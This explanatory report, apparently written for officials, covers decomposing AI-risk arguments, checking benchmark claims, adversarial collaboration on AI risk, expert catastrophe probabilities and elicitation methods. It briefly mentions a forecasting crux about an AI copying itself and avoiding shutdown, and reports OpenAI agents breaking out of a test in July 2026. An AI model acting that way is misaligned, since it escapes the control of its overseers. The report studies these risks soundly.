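Nearly half of the root disagreements about employment were over forecasts, because the two sides mainly disagree about whether new jobs will replace lost ones as they have in the past. Disputes about AI companions turned on values and definitions more often than expected, but the researchers examined too few conclusions to be confident of this.

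The exact percentages may be unreliable for several reasons. One host chose the guests and asked the questions, and a technology podcast draws people who like to argue about mechanisms. The 9,182 pairs on existential risk come from only 193 conclusions, though the researchers allowed for this in their margins of error. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they worked from the models' summaries, so they could not have noticed anything the summaries had lost. They also did not check the step that matters most here, in which the models find and label the disagreements. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict 74% of the time and placed it at exactly the same point 60% of the time. When both found a conflict, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. The models also supplied the unstated premises, so if a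 guest's argument had a gap, they would have filled it with something sensible.

### One argument in full

An official can use the same scheme with pen and paper. Suppose someone tells a minister, "AI is speeding up AI research, so governments must act before the evidence is public." This argument states one premise and implies another. To find the rest, the official asks what else must be true for the conclusion to follow. Unlike the podcast researchers, the official can usually check the answer with the speaker. The argument needs at least eight premises.

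| Premise | Type | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Speeding up AI research" means that models improve faster than they would without AI's help | Definition | The official, by asking the speaker |
| The best models are improving faster than they used to | Current fact | The official, from public data on released models; an outside tester for the rest |
| AI's help is a main cause of this | Cause | An outside tester with access to company records |
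| The speed-up will continue | Forecast | Nobody yet, though an outside tester can look for bottlenecks |
| Faster research makes serious harm more likely, because safety work will not keep up | Cause | Outside testers, in part, by testing today's safeguards |
| If governments wait for publication, it will be too late | Forecast | The official, in part, from disclosure rules and the time a law takes |
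| The proposed action would reduce the harm | Cause | The official, in part, from experience with similar rules; outside experts for the technical side |
| It is better to risk acting wrongly than to risk acting too late | Value | Nobody; ministers have to choose |

The definition is worth settling first, because "speeding up AI research" might mean that engineers write more code, researchers run more experiments, or models improve sooner. A company could triple its output of code without getting a better model any earlier, so evidence for one meaning may not be evidence for another.

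METR, an outside tester, guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. An official should record this as one tester's judgement based on unpublished data. Analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggest asking how strong the evidence is for and against any risk. Officials can ask the same about a single premise, to distinguish one with good evidence on both sides from one that nobody has investigated, even if an expert would give both a 50% chance.

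Officials know more than AI researchers about how long a government takes to act. They may also notice that the argument depends on publication being the only way for a government to see the evidence. If the company could show it to officials in confidence, the government might not have to choose between waiting and acting without the evidence. The speaker could fairly reply that METR's researchers saw such evidence and were still unsure what it meant, so waiting for it would help less than it seems.

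The official also has to find out what "act" means, because the cruxes depend on it. A crux is a premise or open question whose answer would change a person's conclusion. Someone who doubts that the speed-up will continue could still support a duty to report serious incidents, so that forecast is not a crux for that decision. It often is a crux for whether to support a long halt to AI development. Two experts can therefore agree about one policy and disagree about another without either changing their mind about AI.

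Splitting up an argument can also make it look weaker than it is. Suppose the official is 80% sure of each of the six premises about facts, causes and forecasts, given the ones before it. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about a 26% chance that all six hold. This is a useful warning about long arguments that seem convincing at every step, but it is not the chance that the government should act, because the case for acting may not need every premise. For example, most of the case would still hold if models were improving faster for some reason other than AI's help.

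### Checking a capability claim against its test

Claims about what AI can do usually rest on benchmark scores, and officials can often see for themselves whether the evidence fits the claim. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

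GPQA is a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialist questions in any science, and very little evidence of general graduate-level reasoning, which some developers have claimed based on such scores.

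For the third question, Salaudeen and colleagues list five kinds of validity, or ways a test can support or fail to support a claim. Civil servants can apply these to METR's estimate, based mainly on an index of benchmark scores, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Content validity depends on whether the test covers everything the claim covers. The index covers tasks that a program or another model can grade, so it supports METR's claim, which is limited to the same kind of task. It does not support the broader claim that all of Anthropic's AI research is going twice as fast, because much research consists of deciding what to try next, which the index does not cover.

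An official judges criterion validity by comparing the result with a measure that people already trust. The closest available measure is the public record, which also shows a speed-up, but a smaller one when METR included other developers' models.

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality people are interested in. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, as METR thought possible, part of the apparent acceleration would come from an error in the starting point. Companies can also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which raises the models' scores more than their ability.

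External validity is how well a result carries over to other settings. Messy work inside a company is a different setting from a benchmark, and METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the number. A minister who hears "twice as fast" without "on tasks that a machine can grade" may support a stricter or looser rule than the evidence justifies.

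An official could make these checks in an afternoon without running any tests, but the checks leave room for judgement. Salaudeen and colleagues call their scoring of GPQA subjective, and they report no trial of whether policymakers who use the guide judge claims more accurately. The checks are also less useful for premises about the future. Even if a benchmark proves less than a company claims, the next model could still be dangerous or impressive.

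### What happened when the two sides looked for cruxes

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, asked people who disagreed about AI risk to find the cruxes of their disagreement. They used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to agree on what evidence would change their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the eight-week project, which had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and two were specialists. The other eleven were concerned about AI risk and were AI safety researchers or other researchers who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project, had recommended some of the concerned participants.

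The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held about 35 moderated video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. Half of the sceptics spent at least 80 hours on this, and half of the concerned group spent at least 31. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, barely moved. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to the newly released GPT-4, rather than to the debate.

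In this project, a crux was a question that would be answered by 2030 and whose answer would, on average, change a participant's forecast a lot. The group came up with about 250 ideas, made quick forecasts on 33 of them and studied four in depth. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

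An example from the report shows why a good question can settle so little of a disagreement. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and thinks a certain finding has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, the sceptic will raise the estimate to about 3.4%, and if it doesn't, lower it to about 0.4%. The finding would more than triple the sceptic's estimate but still leave it far below the concerned group's 20%.

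The researchers tested four explanations for why the two groups' views had moved so little. Misunderstanding was a poor explanation, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement, but longer-term expectations explained much more. Both groups gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

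The remaining explanation was that the groups differed about more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group took as its starting point the many species that have died out since humans arrived, and gave such arguments more weight. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that this difference may come from the subject, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain in several steps how it would happen, while sceptics can point to humanity's long record of survival. Either way, an official could ask both sides how they would judge a many-step argument on a subject they don't care about.

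Opponents change their minds more often when they can run an experiment. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had done research with their opponents, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Opponents cannot run such an experiment on a dispute about the year 2100, though some evidence has come in since the project ended. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 come closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, although breaking out of a test is not the same as copying oneself and resisting shutdown.

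Early forecasts have not shown which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the forecasts on 38 short-term questions from the tournament where it had found the sceptics. Superforecasters and specialists did equally well overall, and both had underestimated AI progress.

Officials can still learn from the project, because they need to choose a policy more than they need the two sides to agree about 2100. Several sceptics thought their own low figures were alarming. One wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". If that view is typical, the 200-fold gap between the groups matters less for some decisions than it seems.

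### Whether people can learn to do this

Argument mapping is a technique teachers use for taking arguments apart. Students write a text's conclusion at the top of a diagram and put the supporting reasons and objections in boxes below it, joined by lines. Some versions give unstated premises a dashed border, so students have to look for what the writer left out.

University results for argument mapping are encouraging but not conclusive. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course. Students improved by about 0.7 standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are, compared with about 0.1 in a normal semester at university. The average was 0.85 in the 15 studies that used mapping intensively. A review summarised by Clearinghouse Unterricht (2023) put the average effect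 of teaching critical thinking, from primary school to adulthood, at 0.30. But van Gelder helped to develop the method, and acknowledged that nobody had yet run a large randomised trial of it. Good instructors were also scarce.

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) added a comparison group. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a twelve-week seminar in which they mapped passages of academic philosophy and received detailed feedback every week. On reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, they gained 2.6 correct answers between the start and the end, while 56 other students gained about 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. The students were not assigned at random, although many in the comparison group had wanted to take the seminar and found it full. The comparison group also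 had no other intensive teaching, so the gain may have come more from the feedback and practice than from the diagrams. Cullen and colleagues point out that other recent mapping courses had effects a third as large on these questions as on the critical thinking test that most earlier studies used. The pooled figure of 0.7 may therefore be too high.

*Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies in higher education, still describes solid evidence as scarce. The participants in all of these mapping studies were students, not officials, so the studies don't show whether a policy adviser would get the same benefit, or would apply the skill to a briefing about AI rather than a passage of philosophy.

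The time needed is an obstacle too. The Princeton students spent about five and a half hours a week on exercises and three in class, roughly 100 hours over the course. Crudele and Raffaghelli's *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping* tested a four-day course, closer in length to civil service training, with Italian university students. The students' scores rose, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of the rise came from taking similar tests three times. A department that cannot spare 100 hours for everyone could train one or two analysts properly, have them map the most important arguments, and send each map to the experts on both sides for correction.

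## Expert probabilities of AI catastrophe and how to read them

Experts put numbers on forecasts more often than on their other premises, and people repeat those numbers more widely than the reasons for them. For example, the prime minister was soon asked about Evan Hubinger's estimate of a species-ending risk above 10%. An official who has to brief on such a figure needs to know what event it covers, by what date and on what assumptions.

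### What "a 10% chance of catastrophe" can mean

Researchers often call an estimated probability of AI catastrophe p(doom), short for "probability of doom". According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally covers human extinction, permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for calculating its probability. Someone who thinks AI systems could well end up running a world in which people still live comfortably might put p(doom) at 40% if loss of power counts as doom and at 2% if only extinction does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires anyone who applies a catastrophe probability to specify at least the event, the setting in which people use the AI, the period, and the evidence and assumptions behind the number.

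The deadline in an estimate matters as much as the event it describes. If a 10% risk between now and 2100 were spread evenly over the years, only about 1.4 percentage points would fall in the next ten. Few people expect an even spread, so an official should also ask for the probability by 2030 or 2035. Many estimates also depend on conditions, such as how fast AI improves or whether governments act.

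A 10% chance of rain is close to a frequency, because forecasters can count how often it rained on similar days. An AI catastrophe will happen once or not at all, so its probability is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects it given what they know. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how analysts can start from an expert's probability and revise it when they get new evidence, such as a model evaluation.

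Even careful researchers can misreport what a forecast measures. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. An early report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030, which is a forecast of a vote. An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, should answer 36%. The institute corrected its wording, but nobody can tell whether each expert was forecasting the vote or giving the probability of rapid progress.

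### Scoring a forecaster

A good forecaster needs to be calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score summarizes a forecaster's record in one number. It is the average of the squared differences between each forecast and its outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so a perfect score is zero.

Suppose a forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each and seven happen. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.09 for each event that happens and 0.49 for each that doesn't, so the average, called the Brier score, is 0.21 (lower is better). Giving all ten events 90% would score 0.25, the same as giving them all 50%, because each of the three misses has a squared gap of 0.81. Giving 90% to the seven events that happen and 10% to the three that don't would score 0.01. A good score therefore requires both calibration and the ability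 to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

The score is nearly useless for judging forecasts of rare disasters. If no catastrophe occurs by 2030, someone who gave it 10% has a squared gap of 0.01 and someone who gave it 0.1% has practically none. That is about the same as the difference between forecasting 70% and 72% for an ordinary event that happens, and it would be negligible once averaged with a few dozen other forecasts.

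### What the experts say

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent exercise on a wide range of AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers in between. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and 272 experts from 37 countries took part between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, and once assuming they would add "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

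Without new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21% for people using AI in weapons and cyberattacks. Eighteen of the 24 risks had an estimate of at least 10%. With pragmatic safeguards, both leading estimates fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%. The drop suggests the experts thought policy could help a good deal, but Saeri and colleagues described the safeguards only briefly, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

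"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw about a 20% chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing harm that "could kill millions". An official who read only that article would not learn that the figure also covered events in which nobody died, such as purely financial disasters.

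Readers also cannot combine the 24 figures into one overall probability. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were unrelated, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask for a joint probability and the risks overlap. For example, a pathogen designed with AI could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

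After three rounds of discussion, most experts expected substantial harm but still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no past cases, including misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. The published percentages are averages, which can hide such a split. If eight experts out of ten say 1% and two say 60%, the average is 12.8%, but the median, or middle answer, is 1%. The panel may also have been more worried than most AI experts, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk tend to be concerned already, and each expert rated risks from their own specialism.

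In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is, by 2100, to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical tasks. An official who thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, and treats every other case as slow, would arrive at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

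The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. A journalist could truthfully report that the same experts put the chance of an AI disaster at 62% or at 0.08%, depending on which event the journalist meant.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Condition | Chance |
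|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | No new safeguards | 21.5% (average) |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | The same | 2030 | Pragmatic safeguards | 12% (average) |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 | Slow progress | 0.08% (median) |
| Panel experts, 2026 | The same | 2030 | Rapid progress | 1% (median) |
| Panel experts, 2026 | The same | 2100 | Slow progress | 2% (median) |
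| Panel experts, 2026 | The same | 2100 | Rapid progress | 10% (median) |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | None | 62% (median) |

Older figures fall in a similar range. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill over 10% of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. In 2023 the group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, though critics suspected that the researchers who replied differed from those who didn't.

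Some of the tournament's short-term forecasts can now be checked, and they show that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other AI measures, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

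Individual forecasters also did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to ask for a group's median rather than one famous person's number. But accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relationship with views on long-term risk, so officials cannot use it to choose between the experts' 12% and the superforecasters' 2%.

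### Collecting judgements by a fixed procedure

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical judgements. It is meant to stop the loudest or most senior person from setting the answer, and to make experts state their uncertainty. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the approach to work by Dalkey and Helmer in 1963. In a Delphi study, the organisers first collect ratings and reasons from each expert separately. They then send everyone the spread of answers and the anonymous reasons, and the experts may revise their ratings. Saeri and colleagues ran two of these revision rounds. The experts never meet, so they can change their minds without embarrassment, but they cannot question each other directly.

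The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it, each expert studies the same material and writes down a first estimate with reasons. The organisers pool these estimates and steer the discussion towards the points of greatest disagreement. The experts then make a second, private estimate, and the organisers combine the results.

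The IDEA protocol also breaks each estimate into four parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used this format with nine cybersecurity experts, who gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two limits. Asking people to choose their own limits and then say how sure they are reduces their tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. The format required a lot of work from the experts. Each gave 50 sets of estimates for one model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, because the model had ten uncertain quantities and they judged each at five levels of AI ability.

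Neither procedure shows which experts deserve more weight. Roger Cooke's classical model does this by mixing in test questions, called seed questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each question an expert gives three values: one the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, one it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one it has a 95% chance of falling below. These split the possible answers into four bins. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true answer fall in the lowest bin, nine in each of the middle two, and one in the highest. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula:

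weight ∝ C × I if C ≥ α, and 0 otherwise.

C is the calibration score, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss the expected pattern by at least as much as this expert did. I is the information score, which rises as the expert's ranges narrow. The cut-off α excludes badly calibrated experts. The organisers choose the value of α that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. An invented example with a cut-off of 0.05 shows the effect.

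| Expert | True answers in the four bins | C | I | C × I | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 39% |
| Precise | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 61% |
| Overconfident | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.5 | 0.015 | 0% |

The precise expert gets the most weight despite a few more misses, because narrow ranges that are usually right are more useful than wide ones. The overconfident expert has the narrowest ranges but misses far too often, so the cut-off excludes their views.

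The method has a mixed record. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that Cooke and a colleague gave their method an advantage by comparing it with simple averaging on the same seed questions, and with the same scoring formula, that had set the weights. Calleo found that if many seed questions depend on one underlying cause, a single surprise makes a good expert miss them all and look bad. In simulations, the standard score failed up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have failed 5%. In three real social science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

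### Test questions for AI

Good seed questions about AI have answers that the organisers already know or will know within months. An AI company's unpublished test results would work if the company agreed to share them with the organisers. METR's time horizons are a public alternative. A time horizon is the length of the longest software task that an AI system can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

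Calleo's problem would be severe here, because benchmark scores and time horizons both depend on the pace of AI progress. An expert who misjudged that pace would miss nearly every question. A better set of questions would include other steps in the argument, such as the cybercrime losses that the FBI reports each year, the number of serious AI incidents that regulators record, and how long governments take to respond to them. Officials could write the questions about government themselves.

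Whether an event counts towards a forecast depends on its exact wording. The institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

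Test questions would show which experts have a realistic sense of their uncertainty about the next year or two, but not who is right about 2100. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, adds that experts struggle to give informed estimates when they have no data to start from, and that few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well. Participants thought that good general forecasters could fill some of the gap.

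### Whether governments should use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecast can provide one only if it has a solid basis, such as a reliable theory or a record of similar events like the accident data car insurers use. For asteroid strikes scientists have both, because they can count thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out the frequency and effects of large ones. For human extinction through AI they have neither, so forecasters rely on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a fairly worried AI expert (at the 75th percentile) gave a probability at least 100 times as high as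 a fairly relaxed superforecaster (at the 25th).

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record cannot make such a judgement credible. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. It would take something like a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better Brier score.

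Exaggeration is easier to catch than that calculation suggests, because the calculation compares scores over all events. A scorer could look only at the events that a forecaster puts at 1%. If none of 300 such unrelated events happens, the forecaster is probably exaggerating, since a calibrated forecaster would see such a run only about 5% of the time. A few hundred forecasts can expose someone who badly inflates small risks. This would still reveal only a general habit, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody knows whether skill with ordinary rare events carries over to AI.

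Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe may be too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Readers may also struggle to make sense of the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, a figure that would be alarming for almost any other technology.

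Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts, but in words. When they call a risk negligible, or say that restricting AI would increase the danger, they rely on estimates that nobody can check. Numbers also let readers see how a forecast changes. On Metaculus, the forecast probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while some newspapers were still predicting peace. The example is a good defence of forecasting but a weaker one of p(doom), because invasions have many precedents and that question had an answer within months.

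Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil, where the essay appeared, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked why governments should not also insist on policies that do good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This principle concerns who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and people can reasonably reject it when the mistake might be irreversible.

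Others argue that policy does not need a precise figure. According to *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. Forecasters can then be less precise, but someone still has to judge that the chance is nearer 1% than one in a million.

In the tournament, AI experts did better than forecasting experts on the AI questions with known answers, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone using these probabilities should prefer forecasting experts. Their main point still holds for any calculation that multiplies a probability by the number of lives at stake. With eight billion people, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths and a 3% chance means 240 million, so the policy would depend on which panel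 was used.

Comparisons within one panel are safer to use. The same experts, answering the same question, thought a catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. If they all exaggerate to a similar degree, the ratio will be less distorted than the figures themselves. An official can also track a panel's median from year to year, provided the question and the membership stay much the same.

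### Separating evidence from ignorance

Andrew Lohn of CSET thinks officials run into trouble because a single probability has to express both chance and ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief in a star is 1/6. Two sides definitely have none, so up to four could, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who had to name a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides they had seen. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from ignorance, and it closes as they see more sides.

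For AI, Lohn suggests three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The ordinary probability is C ÷ (C + N). An expert who says 25% might mean C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0, or C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. The first expert claims to understand the matter well, while the second has hardly any evidence either way. A minister might want to pay for safeguards in response to the first answer and for research in response to the second.

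In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, the sceptics' and the concerned group's initial estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differed by a factor of 250. The same idea could explain part of that gap. Lohn shows that two groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. Nobody asked the participants about this, so it is only a possibility. Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for the probability alongside the strength of the evidence on each side.

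Asking experts about their evidence is easy and would improve most meetings with them. Combining several experts' answers is less dependable. Suppose one expert assigns 15% certainty to catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If both say they don't know about the rest, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If both instead assign the rest to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the rule the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. An official can use the answers to guide the conversation without combining them.

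### Probability in words

Most briefings give probabilities in words, and readers interpret them differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent then proposed fixed ranges for such phrases. Richards Heuer, another CIA analyst, asked 23 NATO officers to assign percentages to a list of these phrases. Their answers, which Hickman reproduces, varied widely and often fell outside Kent's ranges.

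The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, and the British and American intelligence services all publish scales that assign numbers to words for probability, but the scales differ.

| Term | IPCC | British intelligence | American intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually or almost certain | 99–100% | 95–100% | 95–99% |
| Very or highly likely | 90–100% | 80–90% | 80–95% |
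| Likely | 66–100% | 55–75% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 25–35% | 20–45% |
| Very or highly unlikely | 0–10% | 10–20% | 5–20% |
| Lowest term on the scale | 0–1% | 0–5% | 1–5% |

An official who copies "unlikely" from a climate report into a security briefing could lead readers to take a 5% chance for a 30% one. Publishing the scale that defines such terms does not solve this, since readers rarely look it up. In experiments in 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the panel intended. People understood the terms better when the numbers appeared beside them in the sentence.

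These scales suit AI catastrophe poorly, because many of the disputed probabilities are below 5%. British analysts would call both the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction and the AI experts' 3% a "remote chance", although the second is about eight times the first. An official should therefore state the number, the event, the deadline, the condition and how much evidence there is. For the 2026 panel that might read: "Half the experts put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% or more if AI progress is rapid. If progress is slow, the middle estimate is 2%. There is no record of similar events to check these judgements against."

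## What AI courses for officials teach, and what trials of training have measured

Governments are teaching large numbers of officials about AI, but most of the courses teach them to use AI tools at work. Only a few deal with claims about what AI can do or how dangerous it might become. Organisers usually report how many people took a course, and sometimes how confident they felt afterwards, but neither measure shows whether anyone judges evidence better. The most useful evidence on that comes from randomised trials, in which researchers decide by lot who takes a course and then compare the groups. Most of these trials tested training in subjects other than AI.

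### Courses on using AI and courses on judging it

Imperial College London runs one of the more technical courses for British civil servants. According to its *AI Fundamentals 2025* (2025), the course consists of eight weekly half-days, costs £500 and is open to people of any grade who work on AI regulation, strategy or systems. Participants start with the basics of machine learning and train a simple model. They then spend two weeks on large language models, including why these models make things up and how agents and reasoning models work. Week four covers data quality and how to check that a model works, week five covers security and AI risks, and week six covers regulation and AI safety. The last two weeks include a project and a panel discussion with people from industry, universities and government.

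Imperial wants participants to become "expert customers" of AI systems. A good customer can ask a supplier sensible questions without knowing how to build the product, and some of those questions also apply to AI risk arguments. For example, week four covers overfitting, where a model learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. An official who understands this will want to know whether a benchmark's questions appeared in a model's training data. Someone who had taken the course would also understand Epoch AI's explanation that the recent acceleration came from reasoning models.

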